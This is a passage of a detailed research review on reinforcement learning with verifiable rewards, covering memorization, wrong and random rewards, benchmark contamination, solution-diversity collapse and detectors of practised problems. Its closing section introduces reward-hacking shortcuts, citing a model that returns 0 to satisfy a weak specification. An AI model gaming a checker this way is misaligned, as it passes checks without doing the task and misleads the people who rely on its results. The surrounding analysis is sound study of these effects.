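Rahman and colleagues' second piece of evidence comes from problems with incorrect stored answers, or wrong labels. They corrupted a fraction of the labels in banks of 2,048 problems. For each affected problem, they sampled 96 responses from the model and stored its most common wrong answer as the correct one.

Most models trained with up to 30% of labels corrupted did about as well on tests as those trained with clean labels. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of labels corrupted. Llama's test results on mathematics and science, and Qwen's on graph puzzles, got worse starting at 50% corruption. Llama's training reward on mathematics barely changed with the level of corruption, so it learned wrong answers almost as easily as right ones. Rahman and colleagues take this as evidence of memorization.

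The choice of wrong answers makes this hard to interpret, because a model may reach its most common mistake by a method that it uses on many problems. A student who always forgets to carry a digit will give the same wrong sum every time without having memorized it. Rewarding the mistake would then strengthen the faulty method. Distinguishing this from memorization would require changing the numbers and checking whether the model makes the corresponding mistake or repeats the stored answer.

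Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, show how easy such answers are to learn. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own wrong answers, its average reward during training was 149% higher than when it trained on correct answers. They describe a loop in which the model is rewarded for mistakes it already tends to make, which discourages exploration.

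They also found that many supposedly wrong answers in earlier work were right. In a first sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one was listed, and in other cases the verifier rejected a correct answer written in a different form. A fuller check removed 16.4% of the data. Rahman and colleagues likewise counted an answer as wrong when their verifier rejected it, so their true rate of corruption may be lower than the nominal one. That could partly explain why the Qwen models tolerated the corruption so well.

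After training on the 12,769 problems whose answers were truly wrong, the model's accuracy on mathematics tests was 8% to 10% lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than after training with a reward for format alone. Its average response on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination also shrank from 1,343 tokens to 932. Wrong labels therefore affected how the model worked on new problems, which one wouldn't expect if it had only stored a list of answers.

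### Correct answers without support

The most direct evidence about reasoning traces comes from what Rahman and colleagues call reasoning faithfulness, a measure of how well the reasoning logically supports the answer. OpenAI's o3 model scored each response 1 if the reasoning formed a coherent derivation of the answer, ½ if it headed towards the answer but had major gaps or errors, and 0 if the answer didn't follow. A response with a wrong answer could still score 1. At each checkpoint, o3 judged 16 attempts at each of eight training problems.

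In mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct responses than Qwen's had full support. Rahman and colleagues infer that Llama had memorized a substantial share of its correct answers and wrote reasoning that didn't lead to them.

They first considered another explanation, that Llama saturated early because it tried too few approaches. But when GPT-4o grouped responses by strategy, Llama's responses to the practised problems were more varied than Qwen's. This advantage disappeared when they counted only fully supported responses.

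The judge is a weak point in this argument. To check it, Rahman and colleagues compared o3's labels with those of two other models on 16 responses. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75 with one model and 0.65 with the other. That is decent, but with 16 responses a single changed label can move kappa by about 0.1. More importantly, all 16 came from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while the claim depends on the judge reading Llama's traces correctly. A small human check found only "fair alignment" with the model judges.

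The scale could also penalize a model for writing tersely. A trace that skips steps may get ½, which doesn't count as full support, even if the model worked the problem out. Judges can also be too lenient, as the panel was when it accepted most of the incorrect security analyses in Li, Ma and colleagues' study.

Even if every label is right, low support doesn't fit the pattern of saturation very well. Llama saturated quickly in all three domains, but its support was clearly lower only in mathematics. In science, support was high for every model, and on graph puzzles Llama's was comparable to Qwen's. Rahman and colleagues respond by combining the two measures, counting the variety of strategies among fully supported responses. Qwen2.5-Math scored highest on this combined measure in all three domains. But this is a different explanation, since a model with few sound strategies may generalize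 poorly without having memorized anything.

Rahman and colleagues describe logical support as a property that a model has before reinforcement learning, and they use it to predict which models will fail. But a model can't have memorized the eight practice problems before the practice began. If Llama's traces already lacked support at that point, the cause must be either weak reasoning or exposure to problems in its earlier training data.

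### Teaching Llama to reason first

Rahman and colleagues tried to establish cause and effect by changing the model before reinforcement learning. They started from the base version of Llama3.2-3B and varied two things. Some copies received further pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Every copy then underwent fine-tuning on the same 43,500 mathematics problems, either on full reasoning traces or on the finished solutions alone. This gives four versions, which then practised a bank of eight problems:

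| Preparation | Fine-tuned on solutions only | Fine-tuned on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| No further pretraining | Flat or worse | Modest gains |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | No substantial gain | Largest gains |

With 70% of labels corrupted, neither version without further pretraining improved meaningfully. The version with both further pretraining and full traces again did best. It also did best when majority votes among the model's own answers replaced the stored answers. Fine-tuning on full traces raised logical support and made training reward rise for longer before saturating.

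The new experiment answers one objection to the comparison between Qwen and Llama. The two families differ in their pretraining data and instruction tuning, and they also trained on different problems because the researchers filtered problems separately for each model. Thinking Machines Lab ran its main reinforcement learning experiments on Llama for a related reason. Qwen's pretraining data improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to measure what reinforcement learning adds. In the new experiment, all four versions share one architecture and differ only in their preparation, so Llama's design is not what stops it from learning from eight problems.

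The experiment doesn't show that better support made the difference. Fine-tuning on full traces also teaches a model to write longer solutions, and probably to check its work and do better mathematics. This fine-tuning used about 1 billion tokens, compared with 0.27 billion for solutions alone. Any of these differences could slow saturation and improve test scores, with better support as a by-product. One could isolate the effect of support by fine-tuning on traces of the same length and difficulty in which some steps no longer lead to the answer.

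Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, which served as a reference, stayed flat or got worse in this experiment, although it had gained 10.8 points on MATH500 in the paper's earlier experiment with eight mathematics problems. The later experiment allowed responses up to four times as long, which may partly explain the difference.

Rahman and colleagues measured generalization on other problems, but a model could learn to solve eight kinds of problem properly without improving much on 500 others, so weak generalization could reflect narrow learning rather than memorization. Changing the numbers in the eight practised problems would test for memorization directly, which none of the evidence so far does. If Llama had memorized the answers, its accuracy would approach 100% on the original problems but stay near where it began on the altered versions.

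### Saturation without memorization

In Wang and colleagues' one-problem runs, models kept improving on unseen problems after saturating, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model stops learning once it saturates. Rahman and colleagues, though, usually saw little further improvement at that stage.

The length of training explains much of the difference. Rahman and colleagues trained for 496 steps, which produced as many rollouts as 248 of Wang and colleagues' steps. But those 496 steps updated the model only as many times as 62 of Wang and colleagues' steps, each of which made eight updates. Training this short would have missed most of the gains that took more than a thousand steps to appear.

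Rahman and colleagues also trained without the entropy bonus that Wang and colleagues' later gains depended on. Small gains after saturation are therefore about what we would expect from Wang and colleagues' account, even without memorization.

The two papers disagree more sharply about Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. Rahman and colleagues found that it needed hundreds of problems. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on two problems, the sail and the circle, raised its MATH500 accuracy from 40.8% to 49.4%, while training on the bank of 1,209 raised it only to 43.2%. If small banks push Llama into memorizing, training on two problems should have led to lower accuracy than training on 1,209.

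Neither result is firm. Wang and colleagues chose their two problems, while Rahman and colleagues drew theirs at random within levels of difficulty. Wang and colleagues also reported the best checkpoints from runs that soon became unstable, which makes a brief improvement look better. But after practising very few problems, Llama improved on new ones by about 9 points in one paper and 11 in the other, so it learned something beyond any answers it memorized.

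## Recalling answers learned before reinforcement learning

A model can also learn an answer before reinforcement learning begins, because the text it learns to predict in pretraining can include published test problems and their solutions. If RLVR then makes those answers easier to elicit, test scores rise without the model learning to reason better or memorizing anything from its problem bank.

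Memorizing the problem bank and recalling answers from pretraining can look the same in a trace, and changing the numbers in a problem would expose both. Memorizing the bank raises scores on the problems the model practised, while recalling answers from pretraining can raise scores on test problems that were never in the bank, which researchers would normally count as generalization. Signs of bank memorization appear only after RLVR, but researchers can look for pretraining contamination before RLVR starts.

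### Training with random or wrong rewards

Contamination became a prominent concern when RLVR seemed to work with rewards that carried no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its MATH500 accuracy still rose by 21.4 points. Shao and colleagues compared this with other rewards:

| Reward | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|
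| Correct stored answers | +29.1 points |
| Majority vote among the model's own answers | +27.1 |
| One problem only | +26.0 |
| Wrong stored answers | +24.1 |
| Random | +21.4 |
| Format only | +13.8 |

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved that rewards assigned by independent coin tosses carry no information about which answers are correct. The improvement must therefore come from abilities or answers the model already has, with help from the prompts and the training algorithm.

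Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move the model. Once a token's probability has risen by, say, 20%, a good reward no longer raises it, but a bad one still lowers it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with probability 0.5, which reaches the limit at 0.6. A token with probability 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its rise. Over many random rewards, this favours whatever the model already tends to write. Wu and colleagues argue that on a contaminated test, the favoured text includes memorized answers.

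Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens when they trained the same model, and that accuracy often rose with clipping turned off. They argue instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts are correct. With accurate rewards, the correct rollouts would together score 3 points above the group average. Random rewards reduce that total by 3 points on average, to zero. The average total is zero for any number of correct rollouts, so this calculation can explain why training is steadier for strong models but not why it improves them.

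### The partial-prompt test

Wu and colleagues tested for contamination by giving each model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a problem and letting it continue with its most likely words. They then checked whether the model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly and whether its continuation contained the correct answer.

One MATH500 problem asks how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, wrote out some reasoning and gave the correct answer, 7. The opening doesn't mention 2²⁴, so the problem was almost certainly in the model's training data. Given the same opening, Llama3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors.

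Results with the first 60% of each MATH500 problem were as follows:

| Model | Reproduced the rest exactly | Correct answer from 60% | Correct answer from full problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 30.8% | 67.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 1.6% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced none of the endings on a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, and answered 2% of the problems correctly. It completed 20% of the problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) but none from the 2025 exam.

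Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in their own run, reported in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Given 80% of each problem, three Qwen models answered 58% to 60% of MATH500 correctly but at most 3.3% of AIME 2025. To check whether Qwen models are simply better at completing questions, they also tested the models on factual questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 12.5% of the endings of these questions, while the Llama model reproduced 19.9%.

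Comparing answers is less informative than comparing completions, because the base Llama model solves only 1.6% of full problems, so its failure on partial ones is weak evidence about its memory. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is a fairer control. It correctly answers 43.6% of full problems and 15.0% of partial ones, keeping about 34% of its accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct keeps a similar 38% (83.6% on full problems and 31.8% on partial ones), while the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps 74%.

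The test is also better evidence of remembered questions than of remembered answers, because a model that has filled in the missing text can then solve the problem in the ordinary way. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved the problems it had reproduced at its usual rate of 72.2%, it would answer about 39% of all the problems correctly, but it answered 53.6% correctly. Remembered solutions could explain the difference, but so could near-exact completions, or the remembered problems being easier than average.

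Qwen's continuations also contained coherent reasoning and valid Python code that was never run. Wu and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data included problems with detailed solutions. If so, a model could recall a whole derivation along with the answer.

### Random rewards on clean problems

If random rewards work by drawing out remembered answers, they should fail on problems that the model can't have seen. Wu and colleagues tested this with RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic expressions from fractions, squares, cubes and whole numbers up to 100. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions at a time and tested it on 300 others. Each expression took either five or ten steps to calculate.

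The answers have many decimal places, so a right-or-wrong reward would almost never be positive. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit instead. For a model's answer a and a correct answer b, with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid division by zero:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

If the correct answer is 8586 and the model outputs 8590, it loses the first half point but keeps almost all of the second, so it scores about 0.5.

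With correct rewards, performance rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step problems. Inverted rewards, which scored wrong answers higher, made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the gains from random rewards on MATH500.

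But besides being new, RandomCalculation tests long decimal arithmetic, while MATH500 tests competition mathematics, and a model that is good at one may be poor at the other. A better test would use clean problems that the model can already often solve.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, found such problems in the Operation part of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen nor Llama reproduced a single ending in the partial-prompt test, but both could often find the right answer in several attempts. Random rewards helped both models:

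| Model | Untrained | Format reward | Random reward | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% | 37.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 68.8% | 69.2% | 76.0% |

Llama gained almost nothing beyond its gain from the format reward. Qwen gained much more, so contamination can't be the only explanation for gains from random rewards.

Newer experiments by Mao and colleagues support this. They used OLMo-2, an open model with public checkpoints from different training stages, and tested it on newly generated arithmetic word problems. At the end of the main pretraining stage, random rewards raised accuracy by only 4.3 points on average, compared with 79.5 for correct rewards. Shortly into the next stage, which used more carefully selected and task-focused text, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs produced most of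 this gain. Across twelve checkpoints from that stage, the average change at each checkpoint ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens while keeping the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. Picking the best run requires knowing the correct answers, so the 68.5% overstates what random rewards do on their own. Still, the model had no problems to learn from, which suggests that training made it better at using what it already knew. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change could be as superficial as choosing words better.

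Prompt format could also explain much of the original result. A chat template, the set of markers that presents a prompt as part of a conversation, lowers Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 accuracy from 72.2% to 50.6%. This drop of 21.6 points is almost exactly the gain from random rewards. The two figures come from different papers, so the match may be partly coincidence, but Wu and colleagues found in their own runs that training mostly brought the model up to the score it already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

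Learning the right format and recalling answers can both contribute to the gains from random rewards. A model that learns to answer in the right format may then give an answer it remembers or one it works out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, treats the cause of these gains as an open question.

### A proposed retrieval circuit

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the mechanism inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared the original model with one trained on incorrect rewards, starting with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text:

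perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

The perplexity of an answer is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and close to 1 if it gives every token a probability close to 1.

As Qwen trained, its perplexity on the correct answers to MATH500 fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Yan and colleagues believe that Qwen was forming a shortcut from the question to a stored answer while getting worse at modelling language in general. On LiveMathBench, both measures stayed high. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves only 7% of those problems, so the correct answers would have high perplexity with or without contamination.

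#### Locating the effect

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the model studied here has 28. In *activation patching*, researchers copy internal values from one model into another at a chosen layer and see what changes. Yan and colleagues copied values from the trained model into the original one. If the original model then gives the correct answer, the copied values probably carry what training changed.

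Copying the output of the MLPs, the parts of each layer thought to store facts, restored more correct answers than copying the output of the attention heads, which move information between words. The effect stayed strong through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Yan and colleagues propose that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a memorized answer and that later layers adapt to the signal. Copying also worked well in earlier layers, so this alone doesn't single out layers 18 to 20. However, a separate comparison of how the model processes supposedly memorized and other problems also showed the largest divergence in layers 18 to 20.

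Restoring the original MLP weights in layers 18 to 20 of the trained model lowered accuracy on supposedly memorized MATH500 problems from 98% to 86%. Restoring layers 21 and 22 instead lowered it by 6 points.

#### Which problems count as memorized

Yan and colleagues treated a problem as memorized if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This also counts problems the model later got right because of better formatting, better reasoning or luck. A model that solves a problem half the time has a one-in-four chance of getting it wrong before training and right afterwards, even if the model hasn't changed.

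The original model scored 78% on the MATH500 group in the weight-restoration experiment, even though the group was supposed to contain problems it had failed, so many of those failures must have depended on chance or the test setup. Training added only 20 points on this group, and restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of them.

#### Turning the effect up and down

Yan and colleagues also changed the activity of individual neurons. They selected ten highly active neurons in each layer, favouring those that push the output towards the correct answer. At layer 18, amplifying the selected neurons raised accuracy on the contaminated sets by 4.4 points, and suppressing them lowered it by 3.8 points.

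These neurons were selected using the correct answers, so amplifying them might help even if the model had memorized nothing. Amplifying them had no consistent effect on clean problems, which counts against this explanation, although those problems are also harder.

A more selective version used a detector at layer 19 to flag suspicious prompts, then suppressed 50 neurons. It flagged none of the 100 LiveMathBench problems and 79 of the 128 MATH500 problems whose answers had gone from wrong to right. The model lost 19 of those 128 correct answers and kept 109, so most of the improvement either didn't depend on these neurons or survived their partial suppression.

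The evidence for the circuit also comes mostly from one model family. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, restoring the same layers reduced correct answers on a group of 38 problems from 15 to 1. Qwen3-8B showed signs of contamination too, but its patching results looked more like those of Llama and OLMo, which showed no sign of the circuit.

Accuracy on LiveMathBench also rose slightly, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. Some of the gains on MATH500 may have the same causes, and selecting problems that went from wrong to right can't distinguish those gains from gains due to recalled answers.

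### What this means for studies of repetition

Both Wang and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues relied heavily on Qwen models and MATH500, so some of the improvement they measured could come from recalled answers. How much is uncertain, especially for the 1.5B models they used for many of their results. Yan and colleagues found a weaker sign of contamination in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B than in the 7B version.

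A random-reward run provides a useful baseline. *Mirage or Method?* trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and tested it on MATH500:

| Training | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.8% |
| Full bank, random rewards | 57.5% |
| One randomly chosen problem | 58.7% |
| One problem chosen by Wang and colleagues' method | 65.2% |
| Full bank, correct rewards | 71.0% |

Training on a random problem with correct rewards did only 1.2 points better than training on the full bank with random rewards, while training on the chosen problem did 7.7 points better. Most of the gain from training on one problem therefore isn't evidence that the model learned from that problem's answer. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct got slightly worse on MATH500 with either problem.

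Training on a single problem can also help without contamination. After training on one randomly chosen logic puzzle, Qwen's accuracy on the clean Operation tasks rose from 27.2% to 60.4%, and Llama's from 60.4% to 73.6%. Models trained on other single puzzles improved on puzzles of the same type but not on other types.

A contaminated test can also hide differences between problem banks. If almost any training helps a model recall the same answers, training on one problem may look as effective as training on 1,209, and a bank with many wrong labels may look nearly as good as a clean one. Wang and colleagues found both results. Heavy repetition could also weaken a model's reasoning on new problems while barely changing its MATH500 score.

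Of Rahman and colleagues' findings, the contrast between Qwen as the learner and Llama as the memorizer is the most open to doubt, because Qwen may have gained partly by recalling test answers from pretraining. If so, both models relied on memory, but only Qwen's memory helped on the test. Their results on science and graph puzzles are less open to this objection, because the evidence of contamination here concerns mathematics tests.

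## How traces on practised problems grow alike

It is hard to tell from a single trace whether the model recalled the answer. But when researchers compare many traces for the same problem, they find that a model's attempts resemble one another more after RLVR than before, especially if the model practised that problem.

### Why rewarding success narrows the range

A right-or-wrong reward is the same for every correct solution, so a model gets no extra reward for keeping several methods. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) explain why training then tends to favour whichever method is already most common.

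Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 50% of attempts and by listing cases in 20%, and fails in the rest. A group of eight attempts contains on average 4 algebraic solutions and 1.6 lists. Every correct attempt gets the same advantage, so algebra receives 2.5 times as much reinforcement in total. For two correct solutions with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected effect of one update is

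change in log(p₁ / p₂) = η × A × K × (p₁ − p₂)

Here η is the size of the training step, A is the advantage of a correct attempt and K is the number of attempts. The more common solution's lead grows, and it grows faster as it gets larger. If listing cases falls to 2% of attempts, it will be absent from 85% of groups of eight, and training can't reinforce a solution that the model doesn't produce.

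Lochab and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with three correct outputs. The output that started with the highest probability ended up with most of it. When all three started equal, GRPO still converged on one, which had come up more often by chance. The surviving method therefore isn't necessarily the best one. The formula treats solutions as separate options, but solutions in a language model share words and parameters, so the real pace will differ. The process also stops once every attempt succeeds.

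The first step of a solution may narrow the most, as *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) predicts for Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Its analysis suggests that RLVR restricts the choice of first operation much more than the choice of later ones.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tried to break the feedback loop. They stored one correct example of each distinct solution that the model found, then had it practise the stored solutions equally often. Both accuracy and the variety of correct solutions improved over the same training without this replay. Returning to a problem therefore doesn't have to narrow the model's solutions, if the rare ones get as much practice as the common ones.

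### More passes, fewer solutions

In ordinary RLVR, each visit to a problem starts from the range of solutions that earlier visits left, so the narrowing compounds. The range also narrows on unpractised problems, because the model uses the same parameters for them. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls this the "transfer of diversity degradation".

d'Aliberti and colleagues measured the loss on new problems. They built puzzles and programming tasks with several correct solutions, along with a checker that identifies which solution a response used. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares of correct responses that use each solution, the chance that two correct responses differ is

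diversity = 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …)

The diversity measure is 0.5 when two solutions are equally common and 0.18 when they split 90–10. It counts only correct responses, so a fall in diversity doesn't just mean the model made fewer mistakes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B for eight passes on each of five kinds of task with three algorithms. Diversity on new problems fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 new Python problems in more than one way, but after training with Dr. GRPO it did so for as few as 22.

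Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B through 20 passes over a bank of competition problems. Most of the benefit came early:

| | After 5 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the training problems | 68.7% | 77.1% |
| Accuracy on two harder tests, one attempt | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| At least one success in 256 attempts, same tests | 75.2% | 70.6% |

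The last row fell because the model no longer solved some problems that it had once solved on rare attempts. But the later passes also added more training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of repeating problems from the effect of training longer.

### Practised problems compared with new ones

In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues compared traces on practised and unpractised problems. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps, about six passes through the problem bank, with 16 attempts at each problem per pass. At several points during training, they sampled 32 traces for each of 300 practised problems. The traces became more alike in wording, logic and meaning under both GRPO and DAPO, whose clipping rule is meant to encourage exploration.

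The researchers then looked for rigid fragments, meaning three-word sequences that appear in at least half of the traces for a problem. GPT-4o sorted these into restatements of the problem, stock phrases such as "let's denote the", symbolic reasoning, and everything else. Symbolic fragments, such as equations and function definitions, increased fastest:

| Training step | Practised problems | Unpractised problems |
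|---|---|---|
| 50 | 856 | 840 |
| 100 | 2,240 | 1,684 |
| 150 | 3,817 | 2,639 |
| 200 | 4,673 | 3,476 |

Practised and unpractised problems had almost equal numbers of rigid fragments at step 50, but by step 200 the practised problems had 34% more. The increase on unpractised problems was still 69% as large, so most of the convergence was a general change in how the model writes. The figures are raw totals, so longer traces or more algebraic problems could raise them.

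Zhang and colleagues also grouped fragments that tend to occur together and treated each group as one reasoning structure. Among practised problems, 44.9% (22 of 49) had at most two structures, compared with 22.45% (11 of 49) of unpractised ones. A gap that large would be unusual by chance, but the gap in problems with at most four structures (33 practised against 27 unpractised) would not.

### Computing Min-kNN distance

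To turn this difference into a test, Zhang and colleagues defined Min-kNN distance, which is low when some of a model's traces are nearly identical. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a value from 0 to 1. The method finds each trace's distance to its nearest neighbour and averages the k smallest:

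Min-kNN = (sum of the k smallest nearest-neighbour distances) / k

Here are four invented traces for the earlier problem about free seats in a hall:

- A: 14 × 12 = 168, 168 − 23 = 145
- B: 12 × 14 = 168, 168 − 23 = 145
- C: 14 × 12 = 168, 145 + 23 = 168
- D: 140 + 28 = 168, 168 − 20 − 3 = 145

Count each number or sign as one unit and ignore the commas. A becomes B with two substitutions in ten units, a distance of 0.2. To turn A into D, one replaces 14, ×, 12 and 23 and inserts a minus sign and a 3. That is six edits, and D has 12 units, so the distance is 0.5. The full set is:

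| | A | B | C | D | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | – | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | – | 0.5 |

With k = 2, the score is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. C and D don't affect it, so the method can detect a tight cluster even when the model sometimes writes something else.

In their tests, Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 traces per problem and set k to 10. They cut each response off at 1,024 tokens, so the score compares only the openings of longer traces. The method needs no access to the model's internal probabilities or an earlier version of the model.

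### How well the test detects practice

The usual summary of a detector is its *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. Here it equals the chance that a randomly chosen practised problem looks more practised than a randomly chosen unpractised one. Guessing gives 0.50 and a perfect detector 1.00. Min-kNN averaged 0.70 over eight models, and perplexity, the best of six other methods, averaged 0.60:

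| Model | Min-kNN | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| SimpleRL-32B | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, knights and knaves | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knights and knaves | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, satisfiability | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, satisfiability | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The first four models are public. Their practised problems came from their own training data, while the unpractised ones came from other collections, such as recent competitions. A detector could therefore score well partly by detecting differences in difficulty or style between the two sets. Perplexity did much better on these models than on the last four, which would fit that explanation.

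The last four rows are a fairer test. Zhang and colleagues trained these models on logic puzzles and compared 50 practised puzzles with 50 new ones of the same kind. Min-kNN still averaged 0.68, even though the models had trained on each practised puzzle only three times. With so few puzzles, though, the lowest result, 0.57, could be due to chance.

An AUC of 0.70 doesn't say how many practised problems a detector will catch at an acceptable rate of false alarms. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, report that figure for other detectors. With false alarms held to 5%, one with an AUC of 0.70 caught 27% of practised problems, while another with an AUC of 0.73 caught only 13%. (Each test had only 30 practised and 30 unpractised problems.)

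Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 problems, of which the model practised 100. At those rates, the better detector flags 27 practised problems and 45 unpractised ones, so most of its flags are wrong. The auditor can judge more reliably whether a whole test set leaked into training, because small differences add up over hundreds of problems. This requires new problems of the same kind for comparison.

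### Evidence from other detectors

Independent work supports the view that practice changes a model's behaviour detectably. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared success rates and word probabilities in trained models with those in copies from before RLVR. Their detector was near chance early in training and improved as the gap grew between accuracy on practised problems and lower accuracy on new ones. Its AUC reached 0.71 to 0.84, but stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 on problems that the model had always solved, even before training. The new problems it wrongly flagged as practised tended to be easy.

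Standard detectors, which measure the probability a model assigns to a known text, do poorly because RLVR never trains the model on a fixed solution. In *From Representation to Readout* (2026), Dai, Hu and colleagues gave Qwen2-7B two rounds of practice on 64 problems. Its accuracy on them rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while accuracy on 64 unpractised problems fell from 13.2% to 8.8%. Two standard detectors still scored 0.49 and 0.50. After two passes of copying written solutions, the same detectors scored about 0.91. RLVR can also hide earlier exposure. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that GRPO made detectors worse at spotting test problems a model had already learned by copying solutions.

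None of this tests Min-kNN itself, and the results for its closest forerunner are a reason for caution. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a model for a second, different solution and measured how closely its pattern of uncertainty matched that of the first. Their method averaged 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another. When Zhang and colleagues retested it on the same kinds of logic puzzle, it scored between 0.43 and 0.54. Gwak and colleagues got 0.70 on one public model but 0.44 and 0.42 on two others. No other group has yet retested Min-kNN in a similar way.

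### What sameness proves

If a model's traces on a problem are unusually alike, it has probably practised that problem. The traces may be alike because the model found a sound method and kept using it, or because it stored the answer and repeats a fixed derivation. Both would get the same low Min-kNN score. Min-kNN also doesn't check correctness, so identical copies of the earlier false trace, in which 14 rows of 12 make 158 seats, would score zero.

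Traces can also be alike without practice on the exact problem. D'Aliberti and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 128 graph-colouring problems built for their benchmark, with eight attempts at each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the model averaged only 1.16 different colourings per problem. A low diversity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how varied the model's answers to similar new problems are.

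The signal doesn't depend on the problems' exact wording. When GPT-4o paraphrased 300 practised problems, Min-kNN's AUC for DAPO-Qwen-32B fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence of a deeper convergence in reasoning. But a paraphrased problem, unlike one with changed numbers, keeps the same answer, so a model could still recall it. Paraphrasing also preserves any difference in difficulty or style between the practised problems and the comparison set.

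Similar traces can come from distillation as well as RLVR. Min-kNN scored 0.76 on problems that OpenR1-Distill-7B had learned by copying another model's traces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the student model inherited some of its teacher's convergence, but copying alone could also make traces more alike.

Varied traces don't rule out heavy practice or memorization either. Wang and colleagues' model still varied its solutions to the sail problem after more than a million attempts. Llama wrote more varied traces on practised problems than Qwen did, although Rahman and colleagues believed Llama was the one memorizing.

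## Shortcuts that satisfy the answer checker

A model can also use a *shortcut*, a general strategy that earns the reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure, even on problems the model hasn't seen before. In Tan's experiment, for example, a model could satisfy a weak specification by returning 0. Unlike a memorized answer, which is useful only on its own problem, returning 0 works wherever a specification requires only that the result not be negative.

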